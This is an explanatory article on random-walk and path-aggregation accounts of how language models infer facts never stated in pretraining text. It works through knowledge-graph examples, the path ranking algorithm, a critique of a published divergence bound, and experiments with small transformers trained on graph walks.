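# Random-walk models of how language models infer unstated facts from pretraining

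## Facts as a graph, and the puzzle of facts never stated

A language model is a computer system that assigns probabilities to the possible next words of a text. Large language models are neural networks with billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. They acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, a long phase of training to predict text, much of it from the web. Afterwards, they can state some facts that appeared in no training text. For example, a model trained on one sentence about where Belgium lies and another about which countries border it may correctly answer a question that neither sentence answers alone. Random-walk models are mathematical accounts of how this happens. They treat the training text as a set of walks through a hidden network of facts, and the trained model as a system that adds up the paths connecting one thing to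 another. Rival accounts also use the network but differ on which facts a model can learn from it.

### A small graph

The network is a knowledge graph. Its nodes are entities (people, places, works, substances), and each edge is labeled with a relation and represents one fact. *A Survey on Knowledge Graphs* (2020) describes such a graph as a set of entities, a set of relations and a set of facts, where each fact is a triple (h, r, t) of head entity, relation and tail entity. The survey notes that no formal definition is widely accepted, but this one is enough for most work on language models. A sentence of ordinary prose tends to contain several triples. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) uses the example that Leonard Nimoy was an actor who played Spock in the science-fiction movie Star Trek. The edges for this sentence include one from Nimoy to his profession,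 one from Nimoy to Spock and one from Spock to Star Trek.

Six triples make a graph small enough to hold in the head:

- (France, neighbour of, Belgium)
- (France, neighbour of, Germany)
- (France, neighbour of, Spain)
- (Belgium, located in, Western Europe)
- (Germany, located in, Western Europe)
- (Spain, located in, Southern Europe)

France's own region is missing. Gaps like this are common in real knowledge graphs, and rules are one way to fill them. A rule is a sequence of relations that implies another relation. For example, "neighbour of" followed by "located in" suggests "located in". Wang, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) give this same rule as their example in *Understanding the Reasoning Ability of Language Models*, which put the random-walk account of language models into its best-known form. One of their test graphs, called Countries, has 227 entities (countries, regions and subregions)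 and only these two relations.

If A is the son of B and B is the son of C, then A is always a grandchild of C. The neighbour rule is weaker. For France, it gives Western Europe through Belgium and Germany but Southern Europe through Spain, and the majority answer is not logically guaranteed to be right. So people who say that a fact "follows" from other facts may mean that it is a strict consequence or merely a good guess. A model that is good at inferring strict consequences may not be good at making such guesses, or vice versa.

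A random walk quantifies the guess. It starts at a node, follows a randomly chosen outgoing edge, and repeats from the node it reaches. From France, it moves to each of the three neighbours with probability 1/3. Each neighbour has only one outgoing edge when edges are read from head to tail, so a two-step walk ends in Western Europe with probability 2/3 and in Southern Europe with probability 1/3. Path aggregation, the central formula of the random-walk accounts, scores a missing fact by a weighted sum of such probabilities, one for each rule.

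### What next-token training rewards

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) compares pretraining to a guessing game that goes back to Claude Shannon. The player guesses a passage word by word and learns the right word after each wrong guess. In pretraining, the correction is a small change to the model's weights that makes the right token more probable the next time a similar context comes up.

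The size of the correction depends on the next-token loss. At each position the model pays a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and training lowers the average of these penalties over a text of T predictions:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "Belgium is located in Western Europe", and treat "Western Europe" as one token. If a model gives this token probability 0.9 after "Belgium is located in", its loss on the token is about 0.11 (with natural logarithms). At probability 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. How the model spreads the remaining probability over the other tokens doesn't affect the loss, because the terms for those tokens drop out of the cross-entropy sum, as Jurafsky and Martin show.

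If no document gives France's region, the training loss contains no term for that missing triple. Two models that agree on every training sentence have the same loss, even if one completes "France is located in" with Western Europe and the other with Southern Europe. The objective doesn't favor either answer over the other, or over "Spock". Yet when Wang and colleagues trained small models from scratch on walks over knowledge graphs, the models accurately completed triples that the training data had left out.

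Part of the explanation must therefore lie in the learner. The same weights serve every prediction, so an update that improves predictions about Belgium also changes predictions about France, in a way that depends on how the network is built. *Generalization or Hallucination?*, a theoretical study of transformers (the architecture behind most current language models), compares two versions of a one-layer transformer. The first uses two separate matrices, the value matrix and the output matrix, to carry information from one token to another, and the second merges them into one. The model with separate matrices learned to draw the unstated implications, but the merged one did not. A product of two matrices is itself a matrix, so the merged model could represent any solution the other one found, but training did not lead it to that solution. The tendency to associate concepts that produced correct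 inferences also produced false ones whenever the training data paired concepts that had no causal link.

A correct answer is weaker evidence of inference than it looks. In the graph above, two of the three "located in" triples end in Western Europe, so a model that always named the most common region would get France right without using its neighbours. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) calls this the relation–object shortcut, in which the model picks whatever answer most often accompanies the wording of the relation, regardless of the subject. In a subject–object shortcut, the model relies on how often "France" and "Western Europe" appear near each other, whatever the relation between them. Portugal would be a better test than France because its only neighbour is Spain, so the rule gives Southern Europe, whereas guessing the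 most common region gives Western Europe.

When a model is trained on the web, researchers often do not know for sure whether it reasoned its way to an answer or memorised it, as Evans (2026) notes in the primer *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*. Small models and artificial graphs are appealing largely because the experimenter has written every training sentence and knows which facts were left out.

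### Recall, combination in the prompt, combination in the weights

Three abilities are easy to confuse. A model that completes "Belgium is located in" is recalling a stored fact. If all six triples are in the prompt and the user asks for France's region, the model has to combine facts from the prompt. As Jurafsky and Martin stress, prompting changes the context and the activity inside the network but not its weights. If the prompt is only "France is located in", the model has to combine facts stored in its weights. The graph-based accounts are about this last ability.

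Researchers often test this with two-hop questions, which take two facts in sequence to answer. Evans gives the example of asking which writer won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. The first fact links Swift to 1989, and the second links 1989 to Camilo José Cela. The year, which the question doesn't name, is the bridge entity that connects the two facts. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) uses puzzles with the same structure of source, bridge and target, and also leaves the bridge out of the prompt.

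Answering two-hop questions and inferring missing triples are closely related tasks, but a two-hop question states both relations and so specifies the path to the answer. A prompt such as "France is located in" states only the relation to be completed. The model must find a suitable rule itself, and it may have to weigh several bridge entities (Belgium, Germany and Spain) that lead to different answers. Applying results from one task to the other therefore requires some care.

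*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models combine facts stored in their weights with how well they combine facts given in the prompt. The researchers sampled chains of one to six facts by random walks over Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and discarded any chain that a model could answer through a direct link between distant entities. To test combination in the weights, they kept only chains for which the model could already answer each fact separately, which ruled out failures of recall. To test combination in the prompt, they wrote out the facts under invented names, so that the model could not rely on memory, and mixed in sixteen decoy chains. On chains of two facts, three large open models (from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families) answered every question when the facts were in the prompt, and between 37% and 64% when the facts were in the weights.

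Models also struggle to combine facts given in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens or more, then gave them three birth years along with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann" and asked for Bob's. The best models scored about 50%, compared with 33% for guessing, and most of that advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. The models in ImplicitHop are far larger, so the two results need not conflict, but together they suggest that even this easier ability develops late. Models have quickly improved at combining facts stored in their weights too, though from a low base. On one set of two-hop questions, Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, measured 9.7% for GPT-4 and 60% for Gemini 3 Pro.

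In all these tests, the model had to answer without writing anything first. Inferring a fact in one pass through the model, without writing out intermediate steps, is called implicit reasoning. The alternative is chain of thought, in which the model first writes "Taylor Swift was born in 1989". The year is then part of the context, and the model only has to recall who won the prize in 1989. Writing out the steps turns a hard problem into two easy ones and lets people read the reasoning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, point out that if models could not combine even two facts implicitly, they would have to write out their reasoning for many complex tasks, and an overseer could follow it.

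"In one pass" describes what happens when someone asks the question, but doesn't specify when the model combined the facts. Evans notes that in some cases part of the reasoning may happen during training, as the model learns a compact way to store its training text. For France, the model could walk from country to neighbour to region when asked, or training could already have placed France near its neighbours in the model's internal representation, so that no walk is needed.

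### Text as a record of a hidden graph

A mathematical account of this inference needs a description of the training data, and the existing accounts share a drastically simplified one, in which the text is a partial record of an underlying graph of facts. In Wang and colleagues (2024), a walk starts at a random entity and follows edges up to a maximum length. Each edge becomes a short sentence, and the sentences from one walk form a paragraph. For example, the walk from France through Belgium becomes "France neighbour of Belgium. Belgium located in Western Europe." Wang and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about pretraining text in general, and call it one of many valid ways to explain how models may come to reason. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the description further by making each triple a separate training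 example, so that no passage contains a whole path.

Representing text as a graph of facts discards much of the text, starting with its wording. In the 2024 experiments, every entity and every relation is a single invented token, so each fact has exactly one form. The 2026 study tried something closer to language on FB15K-237, a graph of 310,116 triples drawn from the Freebase database. It expressed the triples as sentences written by GPT-4, as sentences from fixed templates, and as random ID numbers. The trends were noisy with sentences and clean with ID numbers, probably because names carry information of their own, and the rest of the study uses the ID numbers.

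The wording of a fact affects what a model can do with it. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) examined 1,302 facts about who wrote what, all of which Qwen2.5-7B could give when asked. It measured which tokens the model's internal state favoured partway through a prompt. At the end of "[title] was written by", the author ranked among the top ten tokens for 78% of the facts. Inside "The person who wrote [title] died in", at the point where the model needs the author as an intermediate step, the figure was at most 0.1% in every layer examined. A knowledge graph uses the same edge for both phrasings, so it cannot represent this difference.

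Representing facts as a graph also removes ambiguity about which entity a name refers to. Jurafsky and Martin give a sentence that refers to one executive as "Victoria Chen", "CFO of Megabucks Banking", "her" and "the 38-year-old", and a reader has to work out that these are all one node. The reverse problem, one name for two nodes, is just as common. For example, "Georgia" is both a country and an American state.

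The 2024 walks choose their starting point and each next step uniformly, whereas the web repeats some facts millions of times and mentions others once. Wang and colleagues grow somewhat more realistic artificial graphs, in which a few entities collect most of the edges, as in real ones. This gives those entities more facts but doesn't repeat any fact more often, because each triple in their corpus still counts as one training example.

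An experimenter who builds a corpus from triples also treats every triple as true, whereas web text includes errors, fiction and outdated facts. The next-token loss penalizes a model for failing to predict a false sentence just as it does for a true one.

The graph is simple enough to reason about, and it turns the puzzle into three questions against which a formal model can be tested. The first is which unstated facts a language model can learn. France's region follows from one two-step rule, but other facts need longer rules or concern entities that the training text never showed in any combination. The second is what data the model needs. The graph has the same six edges whether the sentence about France and Belgium appears next to the one about Belgium and Western Europe or in an unrelated document. The third is how large the model must be. Wang, Tan and colleagues look for the smallest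 model that completes a given graph as well as any model can, whereas the usual expectation is that more parameters always help.

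## Scoring a missing fact by summing the paths that lead to it

Researchers used random walks to fill gaps in knowledge graphs well before anyone applied them to language models. In *Random Walk Inference and Learning in A Large Scale Knowledge Base*, Lao, Mitchell and Cohen (2011) worked with NELL (the Never-Ending Language Learner), a program that had been extracting facts from web pages since January 2010. By March 2011, it held about half a million facts with fairly high confidence. Some were wrong and many true facts were missing, so strict logical rules worked badly. Lao and colleagues wanted a method that could add up many uncertain pieces of evidence. The path-aggregation account of language models is adapted from their formula.

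### The path ranking algorithm

Suppose the missing fact is the league in which the American football player Hines Ward plays. A promising rule is "plays for team" followed by "team plays in league". The path ranking algorithm considers a random walk that starts at Ward and follows this rule, choosing uniformly at each step among the edges with the required relation. In NELL's graph, Ward has one team, the Steelers, and the Steelers have one league, the NFL, so the walk reaches the NFL with probability 1. For Eli Manning, the same rule reaches the NFL with probability only 1/2. Manning's team is the Giants, and NELL had a single node for both the New York football team and the San Francisco baseball team of that name, with an edge to each sport's league.

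Write P(e | s, h) for the probability that a walk from entity s following rule h ends at entity e. If r is the last relation in h, and h′ is the rule without it, then

$$P(e\mid s,h)=\sum_{e'}P(e'\mid s,h')\cdot\frac{1}{N_r(e')}$$

The sum runs over the entities e′ that have an r edge to e, and N_r(e′) is the number of r edges leaving e′. Under the empty rule, the walk stays at s with probability 1.

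Each rule gives one number for each pair of entities. These numbers are the inputs to logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes or no from a weighted sum, which finds a weight for each rule from positive and negative examples. For "plays in league", the positive examples are athletes paired with leagues that the graph already lists for them, and the negative examples pair the same athletes with other nodes. To fill a gap, the algorithm ranks the candidates by their weighted sums.

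Most possible rules are useless. NELL's graph had an average of 15,376 possible rules per prediction task when rules could have up to three relations, and 1.9 million when they could have up to four. Lao and colleagues kept a rule only if at least 1% of the training queries could follow it and it reached a correct answer at least once. That left 136 rules of up to three relations. A penalty on large weights then set many weights to exactly zero, which reduced the number of rules to 63.

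Paid raters then judged the new facts for eight relations on which NELL's existing logical rule learner had also found rules. In the top ten predictions for each relation, the two methods did about equally well, with 79% correct for path ranking and 76% for the logical rules. In the top 1,000, path ranking got 62% correct and the logical rules got 7%. Much of this gap comes from coverage, because missing predictions were counted as wrong, and the logical rules applied to at most 332 queries per relation while path ranking gave answers for about 6,600. The raters were also rather unreliable, since their majority vote agreed with one researcher's labels on 74 of 100 facts.

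One of the two highest-weighted rules for "plays in league" was "is a", then "is a" in reverse, then "plays in league". A walk following this rule goes from an athlete to the category of athletes, then to a random athlete, then to that athlete's league. It reaches each league with a probability equal to the league's share of athletes, so following the rule amounts to guessing the most common league. This is essentially the relation–object shortcut expressed as a path. If walks on a graph can follow category edges backwards, a model that takes the shortcut also aggregates paths. A test of path aggregation there has to separate this rule from the more informative ones.

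### The same sum as a model of a language model

Wang and Wang (2023), in *Reasoning Ability Emerges in Large Language Models as Aggregation of Reasoning Paths*, proposed that language models predict unseen facts using a path ranking algorithm. In a longer 2024 study, Wang and colleagues claimed more cautiously that a weighted sum of path probabilities is "a reasonable way to explain how LMs reason". They compared the model's output with the output of this formula. A close match would not show that the network contains a list of rules or carries out a walk, because different computations can produce the same probabilities. Wang and colleagues also did not derive the formula from the next-token loss, but argued that if text consists of walks, entities joined by a path tend to occur near each other, and a model trained on that text can learn to move from one to the other.

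To compare the two, they give the language model a head entity and a relation, such as "France located in", and take its next-token scores. They keep only the scores for entities and convert these into probabilities that add up to 1. The formula produces a second set of probabilities for the same entities in three stages.

The calculation begins with the probability of reaching a tail entity by a rule. For a rule h = [r₁, …, rₙ], Wang and colleagues multiply the step probabilities along each path that follows the rule, then add up the paths:

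$$P(e_n\mid e_0,h)=\sum_{\text{paths following }h}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{|C(e_{i-1})|}$$

Here |C(e)| is the number of nodes the walk can move to from e. If two paths follow the same rule to the same node, as the paths through Belgium and Germany do, the sum includes both.

Next comes the score. Each relation r that someone might ask about has its own weight w_r(h) for each rule, and the score of a candidate answer is the weighted sum over rules:

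$$S_w(e_2\mid e_1,r)=\sum_{h}w_r(h)\,P(e_2\mid e_1,h)$$

Finally, a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total over all entities:

$$P_w(e_2\mid e_1,r)=\frac{\exp\big(S_w(e_2\mid e_1,r)/T\big)}{\sum_{e}\exp\big(S_w(e\mid e_1,r)/T\big)}$$

The temperature T controls how strongly the probabilities favour the highest score. Language models' raw scores vary over a much wider range than path probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, so Wang and colleagues set T to 0.01 to make the two comparable.

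The step probability differs from the one in the path ranking algorithm. Wang and colleagues write it as P(eᵢ | eᵢ₋₁, rᵢ), which suggests a choice among edges with the relation rᵢ, as in the 2011 method, yet they set it equal to 1/|C(eᵢ₋₁)|. They never define C(e), but they use the same symbol for the set from which the walks in their training data choose the next node, and those walks can follow any relation. If C(e) has the same meaning here, a walk can leave the rule at any step, and P(e | e₁, h) is the probability that an unconstrained walk follows the rule and ends at e.

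### France, worked through

Borders run both ways, so suppose that each of France's three neighbours in the small graph also has an edge back to France. Each neighbour then has two outgoing edges, one to France and one to its region. From France, a walk reaches Belgium with probability 1/3 and goes on to Western Europe with probability 1/2, so this path has probability 1/6. The path through Germany has the same probability, and so does the path through Spain to Southern Europe. For the rule "neighbour of, located in", the totals are

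$$P(\text{Western Europe}\mid\text{France},h)=\tfrac16+\tfrac16=\tfrac13,\qquad P(\text{Southern Europe}\mid\text{France},h)=\tfrac16$$

Walks return to France with the remaining probability of 1/2. If the rule has weight 1 and is the only rule, these totals are also the scores.

In a softmax, the ratio of two answers' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, divided by T. The difference here is 1/6. At T = 0.1, Western Europe is exp(1.67) ≈ 5.3 times as probable as Southern Europe. At T = 0.01, it is exp(16.67) ≈ 17 million times as probable. The middle columns of the table treat the two regions as the only candidates. The last column adds 225 entities with a score of zero, to make the graph as large as Countries.

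| Temperature | Western Europe | Southern Europe | Western Europe among 227 entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.99999994 | 0.00000006 | nearly 1 |

An entity that no path reaches still gets exp(0) = 1 in the softmax, and at T = 0.1, 225 such entities together get more probability than the two regions. The formula therefore needs a low temperature to give a confident answer even in a small graph. But at T = 0.01, a modest majority among France's neighbours becomes near certainty. The most probable answer is the same at every temperature, so T doesn't affect comparisons of accuracy, but it strongly affects comparisons of whole probability distributions.

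The scores also depend on the choice of step probability. The 2011 version ignores the edges back to France, so the scores return to 2/3 and 1/3. This doubles the difference between them, and Western Europe gets 0.97 at T = 0.1. If Germany is given all nine of its real neighbours, and so has ten outgoing edges, the 2011 scores don't change. With uniform steps over all edges, however, the probability of the path through Germany drops from 1/6 to 1/30, Western Europe's score becomes 1/5, and its two-way probability at T = 0.1 falls to 0.58. Germany's region is no worse a clue to France's than before, but the formula gives it less weight because Germany has more edges.

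Wang and colleagues also define an unweighted version, P_s, in which every rule in use has weight 1. If we add Portugal, which borders only Spain and lies in Southern Europe, Spain now has three outgoing edges, so the two-step path from France through Spain has probability 1/9. The three-step rule "neighbour of, neighbour of, located in" adds a path through Spain and Portugal, with probability 1/3 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/18. In the unweighted version, Southern Europe scores 1/9 + 1/18 = 1/6. If the longer rule instead has weight 0.2, the score is about 0.12. A neighbour's neighbour tells us less about where France is than a neighbour does, but the unweighted version accounts for this only to the extent that longer paths tend to have lower probabilities.

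### Where the weights come from

As in the 2011 method, Wang and colleagues fit the weights by logistic regression, separately for each relation. They first search the graph for paths, up to a maximum length, between pairs of entities that the relation already joins. They keep the rules that have more than a minimum number of such paths and give all others weight zero. They have to restrict the rules because the number of possible rules grows quickly with the number of relations. Countries, which has two relations, allows 2,046 rules of up to ten steps, while UMLS, a medical graph with 49 relations, allows about 80 million billion rules of exactly ten steps.

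The classifier then estimates the probability that relation r joins a given pair of entities as

$$p=\frac{\exp(S_w)}{1+\exp(S_w)}$$

It adjusts the weights to make p high for triples with relation r and low for triples with other relations, and again penalizes large weights. A rule's weight can be negative, in which case paths that follow the rule count against an answer.

Wang and colleagues justify this step with Bayes' rule. If every pair of head and tail entities is equally likely, the probability of a tail given the head and the relation is proportional to the probability of the relation given the pair. This holds over all pairs, but the negative examples include only pairs that some other relation joins. In Countries, the negatives for "located in" are therefore pairs of neighbouring countries. The rule "neighbour of, located in" always ends in a region, so it contributes nothing on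 these negatives. Belgium and Southern Europe are never a negative pair, because no relation joins them. The classifier thus learns which rules lead from a country to its region, but training does not penalise it when those rules also lead to the wrong region. By contrast, the negatives in the 2011 method pair an athlete with other nodes, which can include the wrong league.

Another complication is that the definition of a rule allows "located in" by itself to suggest "located in". During fitting, this one-step rule has a positive value for every positive example because the edge is in the graph, but it is useless for a missing fact, whose edge is absent. Unless the researchers hide each example's edge while fitting, which the paper doesn't mention, the one-step rule can take weight away from the rules needed to infer missing facts.

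The formula for p also has no temperature, so the fit effectively uses T = 1, and the later division by 0.01 multiplies every fitted weight by 100. These problems don't rule out path aggregation as a description of language models, but a language model could match or beat the weighted formula partly because the fit produced poor weights. Such a result is therefore only weak evidence about how the model reasons.

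### A bound on the difference between two sets of answers

If the formula and the language model give similar answers, do they also rely on similar rules? Wang and colleagues offer a theorem, their Proposition 2.1, that connects the two. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{e}P(e)\ln\frac{P(e)}{Q(e)}$$

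This is the average extra loss when a model predicts with Q but the answers come from P. It is zero only if P and Q are the same.

The proposition assumes that both systems pick a rule at random and then follow it. The formula picks rule h with probability p(h), the language model with probability q(h), and each set of probabilities adds up to 1. For a fixed head entity and relation, their answer distributions are then mixtures:

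$$P_w(e)=\sum_h P(e\mid h)\,p(h),\qquad P_{LM}(e)=\sum_h P(e\mid h)\,q(h)$$

According to the proposition, the divergence between the answers is at most the divergence between the rule probabilities, D(P_w ‖ P_LM) ≤ D(p ‖ q).

The proof uses the log-sum inequality. For non-negative numbers a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, …,

$$\Big(\sum_i a_i\Big)\ln\frac{\sum_i a_i}{\sum_i b_i}\ \le\ \sum_i a_i\ln\frac{a_i}{b_i}$$

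Fix an answer e, and let a be P(e | h)p(h) and b be P(e | h)q(h) for each rule h. The left side is then the term for e in the divergence between the answers. On the right, P(e | h) cancels inside the logarithm. Adding up over all answers gives

$$D(P_w\,\|\,P_{LM})\ \le\ \sum_h p(h)\ln\frac{p(h)}{q(h)}\sum_e P(e\mid h)$$

If a walk following rule h always ends at some entity, the last sum is 1, and the right side is D(p ‖ q). The published proof uses the same argument but drops the logarithm after the first step and inverts the ratio. Correcting these two errors fixes the proof.

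We can check the proposition numerically on the graph with Portugal, using the 2011 step probability and counting only walks that complete the rule. The two-step rule gives Western Europe with probability 2/3 and Southern Europe with probability 1/3, while the three-step rule always gives Southern Europe. If the formula uses these rules with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the language model uses them with probability 0.5 each, the formula gives Western Europe a probability of 0.60 and the language model gives it 0.33. The divergence between the answers is 0.15, which is less than the 0.37 between the rule probabilities, as the proposition requires.

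The proof assumes that the probabilities P(e | h) add up to 1 for each rule, but they don't when steps can follow any edge. In the original France example, they add up to 1/2. A mixture of such rules is not a probability distribution, so the equations for the two mixtures can't hold as written. The 2011 step probability solves most of this problem. Walks that reach a dead end still lose probability, so the remaining probabilities need rescaling, and a rule that no path from the head entity can follow must get probability zero. The rule probabilities then have to depend on the head entity, whereas the weights w_r(h) depend only on the relation.

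A more serious problem is that P_w is a softmax of sums, not a mixture. With only the two-step rule, a mixture has to give Western Europe 2/3, because it has no other rule to weight. The softmax can give it almost any probability above 1/2, depending on the weight and the temperature. With several rules, a mixture can't give an answer a higher probability than the highest that any single rule gives it. A softmax can, because adding scores multiplies their exponentials, so several rules that each slightly favour Western Europe can together make it nearly certain. Unlike a mixture, a softmax also gives some probability to entities that no rule reaches. The proposition therefore doesn't apply to the distribution that Wang and colleagues calculate.

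The proposition also assumes that once the language model has chosen a rule, its answers follow the graph's walk probabilities exactly. Without this assumption, any model's answer can be written as a sum over rules, because the model is free to follow each rule in its own way. Wang and colleagues get the assumption from the condition that the model has "effectively learned the random walk data distribution". That condition is close to the hypothesis under test, so the proposition can't count as evidence for that hypothesis.

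Even where the premises hold, the divergence between answers sets only a lower limit on the divergence between rule probabilities, which is less useful than an upper limit. A small divergence between answers therefore doesn't rule out a large one between rule probabilities. Suppose two rules lead to the same regions with the same probabilities. If one system uses the first rule 90% of the time and the other uses it 10%, their answers are identical, though the divergence between their rule probabilities is 1.76. The bound therefore doesn't fully support Wang and colleagues' statement that the divergence between answers "reflects" how the language model assigns probability to rules.

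### What path aggregation predicts

The formula predicts which missing facts a model will infer and what mistakes it will make, so it can be tested without the bound.

- A model should do best on facts that short and reliable rules support, especially if several paths agree. Each extra step multiplies a path's probability by one over the number of available edges. If every node has ten, a single two-step path has probability 1/100 and a single four-step path 1/10,000. A long rule can still matter if many paths follow it to the same place, or if it has a large weight.

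- If no path leads from the head entity to the right answer, the formula gives that answer a score of zero. If no rule in use reaches any entity, all the scores are zero and the softmax is uniform, so each of the 227 entities in Countries would get 0.4%. A language model that does better in such a case must be using something else, such as the most common answer for the relation.

- Mistakes should follow the paths. Denmark's only neighbour on the European mainland is Germany, so the neighbour rule leads to Western Europe, whereas the United Nations places Denmark in Northern Europe. A model that aggregates paths should make this mistake, and at a low temperature it should make it confidently. This is a sharper test than accuracy, because many methods can get the easy countries right.

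- Well-connected bridge entities should count for less, as Germany does when it has ten edges. This prediction depends on uniform steps over all edges and disappears with the 2011 step probability, so an experiment that varied only the bridge's unrelated edges could tell the two versions apart.

- Allowing longer rules should hurt the unweighted version more than the weighted one, particularly in a graph with few relations, where long rules mostly add noise. The weighted version can give long rules little weight. But Wang and colleagues suspect that the validity of a long rule depends on the head entity, and weights that depend only on the relation cannot capture this. A language model might learn weights that do, and then it should outperform the formula.

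- The walks in the training text should have a best length. A walk of one step is a single triple and contains no complete two-step path. A very long walk passes through many unrelated facts, and Wang and colleagues add that it makes any two entities about equally likely to appear together, so appearing together tells the model little.

The formula for P_w depends only on the graph, so putting every triple in its own document would leave all the scores unchanged. The prediction about walk length, which implies that such a corpus is worse, also requires the assumption that the model can only aggregate paths it has seen written out during training. Wang and colleagues make this assumption, but it could fail even if the formula describes the model's answers well.

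## Small transformers trained on walks over a graph

In 2024, Wang and colleagues ran the main early test of path aggregation, comparing the formula's predictions with those of small models trained on walks.

### The graphs and the training text

All the models used the architecture of the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, a transformer from 2019. Training started from random weights and used only invented tokens, so all the models' information about a graph came from the walks.

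The maximum walk length differed between models. Wang and colleagues joined the paragraphs from separate walks, with a separator token between them, and cut the result into chunks of equal length. One chunk could therefore hold many unrelated walks, which matters for the effect of walk length.

| Graph | Subject | Entities | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | countries, subregions and regions | 227 | 2 |
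| UMLS | medicine | 135 | 49 |
| Kinship | family ties in the Alyawarra tribe of Central Australia | 104 | 26 |
| NELL-995 | facts that NELL extracted from the web | 75,492 | 200 |
| FB15K-237 | general facts from Freebase | 14,505 | 237 |

These versions of the graphs come from *Go for a Walk and Arrive at the Answer* (2017), which introduced MINERVA, a program that learns by trial and error which edges to follow towards an answer.

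A model's answer to a test prompt was the entity it scored highest, and any valid tail counted as correct. The test entities could appear inside longer training walks, so the results don't measure performance on held-out entities, which never appear in a composed training example.

### Measuring the distance from the formula

For each of the Countries and UMLS graphs, Wang and colleagues trained ten language models, with maximum walk lengths from 1 to 10. They also calculated weighted and unweighted path sums, each with maximum rule lengths from 1 to 10. They then compared every model with every version of each sum by averaging the KL divergence over the test questions. The paper shows the resulting 100 comparisons per graph for each type of sum as a heat map.

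The paper leaves out the other three graphs because finding every long path takes too much computation. It calls Countries and UMLS the smallest two, though Kinship has fewer entities than either, so the ranking is presumably by number of triples.

The divergence here is D(P_w ‖ P_LM), with the formula's distribution first. If the formula is nearly certain of one answer, the divergence is close to the negative logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to that answer, which is the model's loss on the question if that answer is the only correct one. The divergence between two accurate predictors will therefore be small however they work. Questions that the formula gets wrong, like the one about Denmark's region, are much more informative, but an average over the whole test set mixes them with the rest.

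### Countries, where the answers are three steps away

Wang and colleagues used the hardest version of Countries, in which every correct answer is three steps from the head entity. For example, a path might go from France to Belgium to Western Europe to Europe.

When the formula's maximum rule length reached three, the divergence between the weighted sum and the language models suddenly dropped. The drop came from a change in the formula, which needs rules of three steps to reach the right region and has low accuracy with shorter ones. Any model that answered the questions well, by whatever method, would suddenly start to agree with the formula at that point, so the drop is weaker confirmation than it looks.

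The language models depended less strictly on walk length. Those trained on walks shorter than three steps still reached "non-trivial accuracy", although no single walk contained a complete path to an answer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models can generalise beyond the reasoning length in their training text, and cite other work in which transformers handle longer sequences than they trained on. If so, the models can join fragments from different walks, and the assumption that they can only aggregate complete paths they have seen is too strong.

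But always naming the most common region would also get some questions right, since there are far fewer regions than countries. The accuracy plots compare the language models with the two versions of the formula but not with this shortcut.

With rules longer than three steps, the weighted sum settled into a stable distribution and kept its accuracy, while the unweighted sum became less accurate and moved steadily further from the language models. Path aggregation predicts this for a graph with so few relations. The language models also kept their accuracy as their training walks grew longer, and they came closer to the weighted sum in both accuracy and divergence.

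On both graphs, the weighted sum was generally closer to the language models than the unweighted sum was. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned that some rules matter more than others. The divergence alone does not establish this, because it also depends on the overall size of the scores. Suppose a language model gives Western Europe 0.84 and Southern Europe 0.16, exactly as the formula did for France at a temperature of 0.1. If we multiply all the formula's weights by ten, the ranking of the answers and the relative importance of the rules stay the same, but the divergence rises from 0 to 0.17. The unweighted scores grow with every rule added, and the fitted weights depend on the penalty used in fitting, but Wang and colleagues used the same temperature of 0.01 for both sums. A fairer comparison would have used the best temperature for each.

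The accuracy results don't have this problem, since temperature cannot change which answer ranks first. On Countries, both accuracy and divergence suggest that something keeps long paths from distorting the language models' predictions, as the fitted weights do for the formula.

### UMLS, where the language model does better than the formula

On UMLS, the language models were consistently more accurate than both versions of the formula. The weighted sum was only slightly better than the unweighted one, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the fit had given many rules similar weights.

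The best rule length is less clear than on Countries. The weighted sum became stable once rules could have about three steps. For each relation in the test set, Wang and colleagues found the length with the most valid paths in the graph, and these lengths averaged 3.14. The lengths with the largest fitted weight averaged 2.75. But both versions of the formula were most accurate when rules had at most two steps.

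Wang and colleagues attribute both this and the language models' advantage to long rules whose validity depends on the head entity, which the formula's weights can't capture. For instance, a rule that leads from a drug through a disease to a symptom might be reliable for antibiotics but useless for painkillers. Wang (2025) similarly writes in the thesis defence slides *Understanding Large Language Models from Pretraining Data Distribution* that the language model "learns better path weights by utilizing context". The only context in this test is the head entity and the relation.

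This is a reasonable guess, but Wang and colleagues did not test it by fitting a formula whose weights depend on the head entity and checking whether it closed the gap. Such a formula would also be much harder to refute. UMLS has 49 relations and therefore 2,401 possible two-step rules, but only 135 candidate answers. With new weights for every pair of head entity and relation, the formula could match a very wide range of answers, including those of a model that did nothing like path aggregation. To be testable, the hypothesis would need to limit how the weights can vary.

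The gap might also come from flaws in the fitting procedure, or the language models may have used information that isn't in the paths, such as which entities most often follow a relation.

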